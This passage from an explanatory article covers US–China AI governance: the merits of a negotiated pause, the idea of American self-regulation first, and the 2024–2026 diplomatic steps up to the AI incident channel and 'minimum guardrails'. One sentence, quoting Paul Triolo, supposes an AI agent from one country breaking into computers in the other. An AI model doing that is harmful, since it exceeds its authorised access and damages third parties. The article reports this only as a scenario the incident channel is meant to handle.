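| Who benefits | The terms of the deal decide | Whoever has built up chips, robots and researchers |

A negotiated delay is hard to sustain because each country knows that the other could break out of the agreement. A delay caused by slow technical progress needs no enforcement, but it doesn't prepare anyone for what follows. If AI stalled until 2036 and then began improving itself, the US and China might have only months to negotiate a pause, with millions of chips unregistered and no trusted monitoring devices.

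If AGI is ten years away even without a pause, governments could also use that time to develop inspections and then agree to a shorter pause near the end. They would have better equipment than under Plan A and a long record of working together, but they would also have to control many more chips.

### Should the United States regulate itself first?

According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo has come to think since publishing Plan A that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. One possible rule would require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20% for research.

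This has an advantage over a grand bargain, because the US can start without China's agreement. It would also give American officials experience inspecting datacentres before they asked to inspect China's. The evidence that Chinese companies copy American models supports Kokotajlo's reasoning for now, although nobody knows how fast those companies would progress without copying.

The argument for regulating first gets weaker if AGI arrives late. A China with its own chips and its own research ideas could keep advancing while American companies slowed down. By the late 2030s, Washington would probably want China to accept the same limits at the same time. Regulating first is therefore more attractive in 2027 than in 2037, even if AGI is still ten years away.

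### What have the two governments agreed so far?

Presidents Xi and Biden agreed in 2024 that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Little else followed until May 2026, when Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

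In September the leaders met in Washington and announced that their governments would discuss the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due by November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Beijing's foreign ministry said only that it respects the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

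The agreement is more limited than its name suggests. The White House gave no starting date for the channel and didn't say which incidents it covers or what information each country would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out.

Paul Triolo, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects the channel to be used when, for example, an AI agent from one country breaks into computers in the other. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and then both would have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant using the channel. McGuire, who helped design the chip controls, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US–China relations allow. China is close enough to the AI frontier to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder to agree on limits.

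On 11 November Bessent said the dialogue now existed, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and said the warning channel was still being set up. Five days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China objected.

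Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must stay under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit there the same day, Trump said he opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

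BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* described promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, so any agreed guardrails must be modest or still undefined.

All of this is closer to Friedman's first steps than to Plan A, which would need inspectors in datacentres and chip factories. The Washington think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to verify them. Both would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2038, but only a later date leaves time to test the verification methods and build them into most of the world's chips.

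The dialogue also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem as long as both were in charge. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so an agreement meant for AGI in the 2030s would have to work for at least one American president who hasn't been elected yet.
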